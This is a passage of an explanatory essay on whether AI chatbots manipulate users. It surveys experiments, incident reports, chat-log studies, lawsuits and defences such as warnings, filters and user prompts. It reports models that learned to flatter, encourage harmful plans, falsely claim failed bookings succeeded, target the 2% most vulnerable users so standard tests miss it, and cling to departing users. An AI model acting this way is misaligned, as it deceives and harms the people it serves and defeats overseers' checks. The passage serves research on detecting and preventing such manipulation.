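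Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that learned to plan ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other article. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan.

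With the left-wing readers, the system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. This made them more likely to click on left-wing articles, so its later recommendations got more clicks. It exploited this effect with four of the five simulated readers, all except the centrist. Like the flattery in the example, the strategy trades a small loss now for a larger gain later. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so they showed that a system can find and use such an effect, not that real readers respond this way.

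It is hard to remove the incentive to change users without making the system worse. One proposal is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a user's original interests would predict, instead of the actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing someone, but it is also penalised for adapting to a user who has become interested in politics on their own. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests predicting how a system would shift people's preferences before releasing it, and allowing only "safe shifts", such as those that would have happened without the system. This requires knowing how people would have changed anyway, for example whether a lonely man who uses a chatbot would have made up with his sister if he had never opened it.

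### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

The experiment that brought this idea to modern chatbots is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and repeated the following steps:

1. The model talked with simulated users, played by another language model.
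2. The simulated users rated its replies.
3. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

They stopped when the ratings no longer improved. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
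|---|---|---|
| Someone tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or violence | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Someone asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails where they can't see it | Hearing nothing about an error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks and nudge them towards it |
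| Someone's political question reveals their own opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model began to behave this way within a few rounds of training. Larger models from a different family, Gemma 2, did too. What the model learned in one situation often carried over to others. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites other experiments in which models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in situations those examples didn't cover.

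Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. They also gave the model a short description of each user. Even when just 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. These users' descriptions usually implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got the same result without that hint.

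The model learns to target vulnerable users because it gets the highest total score by being helpful to the 98% of users who aren't vulnerable and harmful to the 2% who are. This targeting also makes the problem hard to find. A model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A tester who talks to such a chatbot will probably see helpful behavior, unless the tester happens to sound like the users it has learned to exploit.

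Williams and colleagues tried two remedies and were surprised by how little they helped. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could make a company think it had solved the problem. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but the model then switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Customers might never suspect this kind of manipulation, whereas they would eventually discover a lie about a booking when they had no ticket.

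When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, the text nearly always described its harmful replies as good for the user. Mythos 5's reasoning contained similarly poor justifications for treating a real software maintainer as simulated. So a company that checks a model's reasoning for bad intentions may find none, even when the model's replies are harmful.

### How much the simulation can show

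The researchers decided what the simulated users would like, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward this behaviour. Williams and colleagues say it was unrealistic that simulated users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. They reply that if 2% of users is enough, only a small minority of real users would have to give this kind of feedback. That seems plausible, but real users may be much harder to tell apart than simulated ones, and most never rate anything.

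The training also rewarded reactions within one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and did not make the model much more harmful. So the experiment doesn't test the strategy from the worked example, in which a chatbot accepts a worse score today to make someone dependent by next week. It shows that training for immediate approval can be enough to produce manipulation if some users approve of things that are bad for them.

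Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which models trained on feedback from real people learned to mislead those reviewers about factual questions and computer code. The reviewers were judging answers for someone else, and a model usually knows nothing about a reviewer. But a chatbot that learns from its own users can use what they have told it.

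### Training on real people's reactions

Companies were already using people's reactions before this experiment. The companion app Chai published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company used past conversations to build a second model that predicted whether a user would carry on after a given reply. In its tests, the chatbot typically drafted four replies, and the app sent the one predicted most likely to keep the user talking. The company didn't retrain the chatbot. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users were still coming back after the trial period.

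The chatbot in those tests is long out of date, but the way Chai labelled its data still shows how training for engagement could reward manipulation. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it at all. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves, but a reply that made someone feel too guilty to leave would have received the same label as one they enjoyed.

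The best-known case at a large company is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users so heavily that they complained. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

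OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company released it because users in A/B tests liked it.

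This is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery that the company didn't want. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation against the training data, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers, which is close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Whether the flattery was manipulation depends on the reply. Excessive praise for a poem probably does little damage to anyone's decisions, but encouraging an impulsive plan might do a lot.

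OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help if people come to regret the flattery. But in the lonely man's case, counting later scores makes flattery the higher-scoring strategy, because once he is dependent he gives high scores every evening. Long-term feedback is safer only if developers can use it to distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones, which they can't do from a record of who came back.

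### Hearts, goodbyes and emoji

Meta trained versions of its chatbot to win "love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It also rewarded the model for being helpful and safe, and varied only the weight given to the hearts. Meta compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million user messages for each.

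| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts was from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The goodbyes appeared because people tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's messages made no sense.

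Rewarding hearts produced a chatbot that says goodbye too soon. Nobody intended this, and it happened with real users, but it is a fairly harmless habit. It also works against engagement, since both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding replies instead could produce a chatbot that tries to keep people from leaving, so it is hard to predict what approval training will do without knowing exactly which reaction is rewarded.

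More worryingly, the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the reward for hearts did little to favor accurate answers. Refusals also rarely earned hearts, even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

Meta's later work on AI characters was more cautious. Nie and colleagues concluded that predictions of users' reactions are too easy to game to use directly in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter. Meta instead relied mainly on trained reviewers, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. It used predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

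This still worked very well for engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public beat the previous one in a week-long test, and the best raised use per active user by 19.4%. The exception, version 12, had scored unusually well on the model used as a proxy for users' preferences, but real use per active user fell by 2.9%. It used too many emoji, among other faults. After that, Nie and colleagues treated very high predicted scores as a warning sign.

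A chatbot that has learned to score well on a flawed measure can therefore annoy real people, and a live test will sometimes catch this. But a live test of engagement can't catch a trick that keeps people talking. Meta also ran safety checks and tracked features such as preachy replies, unnecessary refusals and emoji, but the published list of these features doesn't include guilt, flattery or dependence. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. It may have been, but these figures don't show how much of the extra engagement came from better conversation and how much from flattery.

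### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

The clearest examples of manipulation in real products come from companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and noted any that used emotional pressure.

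The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five is 37.4%, though the figure in the paper's summary is 43%. The share was zero on Flourish, a mental wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting at something interesting to come and, in role-play, grabbing the user's arm.

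De Freitas and colleagues tested whether this works by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied either politely or with one of five tactics, and people could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to stop using the app |
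|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 (no clear difference) |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 (no clear difference) |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

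The paper's headline claim, that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the curiosity hook in the second row. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again, but the hook kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. An app that used it every day would gain about eight hours a year from each user if the effect never wore off, though it probably would.

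Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hook, and anger explained part of the increase in messages for all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them. If success were measured by the number of replies, all of these messages would count towards it.

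The curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it seems to work without much of a relationship. The experiments can't show how a hook affects someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months. That person might feel more obliged to stay, or might have learned that the "one more thing" isn't worth hearing.

The audit also doesn't show that engagement training caused these replies. Developers could have asked for clingy characters in the system prompt, or the models could have picked up the behaviour from fiction, where characters often beg each other not to go. Chai had openly described selecting replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Its methods may have changed since 2023, but its low rate makes it hard to explain the differences between apps by engagement training alone. The audit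 found none of these tactics in Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without them.

### Does the risk of losing customers stop it?

Commercial pressure may lead companies to stop their chatbots from manipulating people, because users who feel manipulated leave, warn their friends and sometimes sue. Some evidence supports this. People who read the arm-grabbing and "I exist solely for you" replies were more willing to quit the app, complain about it and say that its maker deserved a lawsuit. Character.ai and Chai have faced legal disputes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days.

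The worked example can show how strong this restraint has to be. With g at 0.9, honesty earns a total of 6.0 and flattery 8.6. If an honest chatbot never loses the man, but a flattering one has a 5% chance of losing him for good before each later evening, the total for flattery falls to 5.8, just below honesty. If the chance is only 1%, flattery earns 7.9 and still comes out ahead. A modest rate of departures can therefore make manipulation less profitable than honesty, but only if people actually leave and the company counts the loss.

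Users may not leave if they don't mind the tactic. The curiosity hook kept people longest, but it didn't make them clearly more likely to quit, complain or think the company deserved to be sued. When asked, they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently not by enough to matter to them. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes such tactics especially attractive to companies.

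People may also keep using a chatbot whose behaviour they dislike, especially if they have fewer people to talk to than they used to. In the British trial of attachment, some participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less.

The loss can also be too small, or come too late, for the company to notice. If a chatbot manipulated only 2% of users and half of them left, the company would lose 1% of its customers and might not be able to tell them from ordinary departures. A seven-day test will miss anyone who leaves in the second month. Lawsuits can penalize a company for seriously harming a few people, which departures alone might not, but they come long after the harm, and someone who has only lost time to a chatbot has little to sue over.

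Customer complaints may even favour subtler tactics. If a company removes whatever people complain about but keeps training for engagement, the remaining tactics will be those that nobody complains about, much as the filtered booking model stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips. The lonely man would probably delete an app that pretended to grab his arm. But if the app told him each night that it had just thought of something about his sister, he might stay another ten minutes without noticing anything to object to.

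## What do records of real long conversations show?

Some chatbots have gone along with users' delusions over thousands of messages, and a few of those users came to serious harm. Such conversations seem to be rare, but with hundreds of millions of users, even a very low rate can mean a lot of people.

In these records, people chose what to talk about and for how long. But nobody controlled what the chatbots did, so the records are much better evidence of what happened than of why it happened.

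### Nineteen people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some answered a survey advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions (beliefs that people keep despite evidence against them). The remaining logs held 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

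About half the logs involved imaginary scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved a chatbot that had supposedly become conscious. One person who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a character from it and fell in love with it. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, another person came to believe they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

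A language model searched the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers checked a small sample of its labels:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages (average across users) | Flagged messages that human reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Called the user or their ideas hugely significant | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it didn't have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
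| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Claimed to understand the user as nobody else did | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The figures for false claims of ability and for grand significance may be far too high, since reviewers rejected most of the flags they checked. The figure for claimed feelings seems more reliable. The averages weight every user equally, so the heaviest user, who accounts for nearly a third of the messages, doesn't dominate them.

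The researchers also checked by hand every message flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. When they wrote about violence (82 messages), it encouraged them in 33% of cases. (The paper also gives 17%, possibly by mistake, since that is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.) Only two or three people wrote five or more messages of either kind, so these percentages describe very few users.

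Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same relative point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may be more likely to turn romantic.

### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

People who are already becoming ill may seek out long conversations with a chatbot because it will discuss their theories for as long as they like. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that television and radio have long shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them.

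All 19 people the researchers found had come to harm, so the sample includes nobody who took the same ideas to the same chatbot and came away unharmed. Chatbots may have agreed just as often with people who later dismissed the ideas. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the agreement caused the harm.

Mehta and colleagues studied the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs, because an experiment that risked making people delusional would be unethical. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of further delusional messages from either side, and how quickly that influence faded. If the chatbot's earlier messages help predict the user's next one after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, that is some evidence that the chatbot influenced the user.

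The chatbot's messages helped predict the user's. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users started weaker but became the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. They raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a little under half, about as much as the user's own earlier messages did.

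These patterns could arise without the chatbot changing anyone's mind. If a user pastes in a new chapter of their theory, both sides may discuss it for the next ten messages, and each side's messages will then help predict the other's. The labelling software also received the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional.

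Some individual cases are more suggestive. One user who believed that an AI was conscious showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". It did more than echo the user, because it argued against other people's objections, which are normally one of a target's main protections. The user might have ignored those objections anyway.

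AI companies could get better evidence without putting anyone at extra risk. When a company replaces a model, it could compare similar users just before and just after the change, since users don't choose the date.

### Would newer models do the same?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users' logs to other models. At each point the new model wrote a reply, which the researchers scored and discarded before continuing with the original conversation. The test therefore shows how a model responds to a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong.

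The original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for one version of Grok 4.20. But the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and when they ran GPT-4o again, it showed such behaviour only 50% of the time. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun, and the improvement is still large.

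Replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the model's input also included 350 earlier messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but the two results may not conflict. OpenAI's published example of that test involved requests for instructions, and a chatbot can refuse to give instructions without discouraging the person from self-harm.

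### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

The logs of 19 people can't show how common such conversations are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The models looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- *Reality distortion* could leave the user with false beliefs. It is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion.
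- *Value judgement distortion* means that the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion* means that the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to an ex.

Severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. The rate depends heavily on the topic and on how severe a case must be to count. When the researchers included moderate cases and combined all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

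The qualifier "potential" is needed because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. Only 0.048% of conversations contained signs, such as acting on a distorted belief, that the user had adopted it. Another 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and immediately regretting it. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since users may never realise what happened or not come back to tell the chatbot.

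The chatbot rarely invented falsehoods. Most often it agreed with something the user already believed, and the user had usually sought that agreement. In some conversations about relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. The lonely man could easily get a similar verdict on his sister by asking for one. But the study rated each conversation separately, so six weeks of mild agreement every evening would count as 42 mild conversations and no severe ones.

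Signs of distorted beliefs or actions were more common among users who seemed strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This fits the idea that attachment gives a chatbot influence. But a crisis may lead people both to become attached and to make decisions they regret, whatever the chatbot says.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret. People seem to mind being misled when they notice it, but someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it's false.

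This real-world evidence gives limited support to the worry that training on approval can reward manipulation. Few people rate their conversations, and a user may like a long conversation for other reasons. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic used to predict which replies people prefer. Choosing replies by its scores neither clearly increased nor clearly reduced disempowering replies.

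### From a small rate to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that these rates amounted to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, respectively.

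The first of those figures could be much too high even if OpenAI's detection system is very accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 of the 800 million really had such signs. The system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everybody else:

160,000 correctly flagged + about 400,000 wrongly flagged = about 560,000

OpenAI would still publish 0.07%, but only two in seven of the people it counted would have the signs. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

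The rate also depends on whether one counts messages or people. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, one-seventh of the rate it found among users. Definitions make an even bigger difference for emotional attachment. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of people's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. If it counted everyone who feels a little sad when a conversation ends, the number would presumably be far higher.

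These figures show that a very large number of vulnerable people may be talking to a chatbot, so even a small harmful tendency in its replies could matter. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because among 800 million people, some would show signs of psychosis in any given week even if they had never used a chatbot.

### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona and six other US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends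 (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint alleges that the company benefits from longer conversations because they give it more data and make users more likely to subscribe, according to the Miami Herald. Private lawsuits make similar claims. In one, lawyers for Allan Brooks, a Canadian, allege that ChatGPT "manipulated his emotions and preyed on his vulnerabilities", The Express Tribune reports. Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find participants, so the lawsuits and the chat logs aren't entirely independent evidence.

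The states and the other plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though an average is little evidence about the few who talk for hours.

Even if the states win, the court might not decide whether ChatGPT caused any particular person's delusions, because the states' claims are partly about whether OpenAI misled people about safety.

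### Manipulation without a plan

The chatbots could have behaved as they did in the logs without having a plan. Having learned to please people could explain much of this behaviour. They also tended to continue in the direction they had already taken, which looks more like a habit than a strategy.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition:

| Account of manipulation | Does endorsing a user's delusion count? |
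|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues: misrepresenting information or exploiting biases in a way likely to damage the user's decisions | Often, whatever produced the reply |
| Noggle's 2025 account: inducing a mistake | Yes, if the reply created or strengthened the false belief |
| Klenk: not caring whether the method shows people real reasons | Yes, if the chatbot would have agreed regardless of the evidence |
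| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Only if the user couldn't easily find out that the chatbot tends to agree with people |
| Baron: recklessness about how one gets one's way | Possibly, with the company as the manipulator, if it ignored warnings |
| Noggle's 1996 account: a deliberate attempt to lead someone astray | No, unless the company or the system intended it |

Florida's case would matter most for the last two accounts. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If that is true, the company might have been reckless even if nobody there wanted to deceive users.

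One objection is that many of these users got what they asked for. The person with the screenplay wanted the chatbot to play a character, and it did. Someone who asks for fiction and knows it is fiction isn't being manipulated. But in some of the Claude conversations, people who thought they were being watched kept asking "am I crazy?", and the chatbot assured them the conspiracy was real. They presumably wanted a true answer, even if they would have given the reassuring answer a thumbs-up.

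## Which defences and rules exist, and do they work?

Warnings shown during a conversation can make people less likely to go along with a manipulative chatbot, at least in experiments lasting under an hour. It's much less clear whether anything protects people from influence spread over months. The commercial filters that researchers have tested against long scams check one message at a time. Most company rules and laws apply only to severe harm or a few specific dangers.

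### Warnings during the conversation

An interface called DISARM labels a chatbot's manipulative replies. After the third reply, it shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then puts a tag under each manipulative reply with the type of pressure used (emotional, cognitive or social). People can click to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

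Smith and colleagues tested DISARM on 488 Americans, who each asked a chatbot about something they were unsure of. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

Some of that difference may come from people not wanting to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after reading a notice that it was manipulative. The experiment also didn't test a warning without explanations or a warning on an honest chatbot, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped or whether a false alarm would make people reject good advice.

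A bigger limitation is that the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and DISARM read that choice, so it didn't have to detect the tactic itself. A scammer's chatbot wouldn't share its tactics. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs hardly more often than by chance. The 78% therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve if somebody could produce them.

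Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that does work from the text. An animated dog sits beside the chat and barks when a separate language model finds one of five patterns in the latest reply, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that had instructions to manipulate them at ten points. Each group had 30 people:

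| Help that people received | Share of manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss did clearly better than no help. The groups were small, so the other methods may also work, and the results don't show that requiring a written answer made the warnings less effective.

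The hotel choice gives the clearest evidence of a benefit. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13% of those given warnings they could dismiss. Many of the chatbot's other suggestions weren't obviously bad, so people who turned them down didn't necessarily make better decisions.

The warnings seem to have worked without teaching people to recognise manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never used the button for flagging a manipulative message, and those with dismissable warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. If people don't learn to spot it, the protection may end when the warnings do. Flattery was especially hard to spot. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. This is discouraging for the lonely man, whose chatbot mostly flatters him.

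### The problem of false alarms

In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog barked at about 87% of the replies the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. It also barked at about 23% of the others, and human reviewers had found manipulation in only 2% of those.

An error rate like that would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one in 100 replies from a real chatbot were manipulative, then in 1,000 replies the dog would bark at about 9 of the 10 manipulative ones and about 224 harmless ones. Only about one bark in 27 would be right, and people would probably start ignoring the dog.

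The detector might also do worse with a real chatbot, because its definitions closely matched the instructions that produced the manipulation. For example, the researchers told the chatbot to describe one option warmly and the other in a single plain sentence, and told the detector to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. A company promoting a hotel could easily make its chatbot's bias less obvious.

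Accurate warnings could also do harm. Smith and colleagues worry that people will assume it is safe to keep talking because a warning system is present. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether warnings would lead people to leave the conversation, which may often be the best response.

### Asking for a table

Users can also protect themselves by changing what they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment with the overpriced sponsored flight, in which a travel assistant had instructions to favour certain airlines. The researchers then added a short request to the user's question:

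| Request | Sponsored flight recommended (average of ten open models) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

Asking for a table cut the rate from 53% to zero with two older OpenAI models. This worked better than changing the assistant's hidden instructions. Telling GPT-4o to act in the customer's interest only reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

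The table itself may not have helped much, since the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone was nearly as effective. The instruction works when users know what they want and can state it as a rule. The models were also shown both flights, whereas a real assistant could leave the cheaper one out of its table.

The researchers didn't test these requests in their most worrying scenario, in which a user described financial distress to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Someone who urgently needs money may not think to ask for a comparison.

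The lonely man has no obvious table to consult about a family quarrel, but he could ask his chatbot to give his sister's side of it. In the DISARM experiment, people asked for another point of view in only 5.5% of their messages. Those who resisted the chatbot in various ways tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

### Why filters miss a slow scam

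Providers can look for manipulation in conversations before the user sees a warning. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used filters on 250 week-long conversations that a language model wrote in the style of romance-baiting fraud. Three experts checked a random 40% of the conversations for realism. The filters scanned each message separately, and one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation.

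| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the filters detected the fraud in the romance-baiting conversations. Every flag they raised was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

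Two of the filters missed every kind of scam because they screen for abusive or toxic language. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught most of the cruder scams. A tax scam contains threats and demands for money, while the first weeks of romance baiting consist of friendly questions, compliments and stories about work, each of which would be harmless coming from a real friend.

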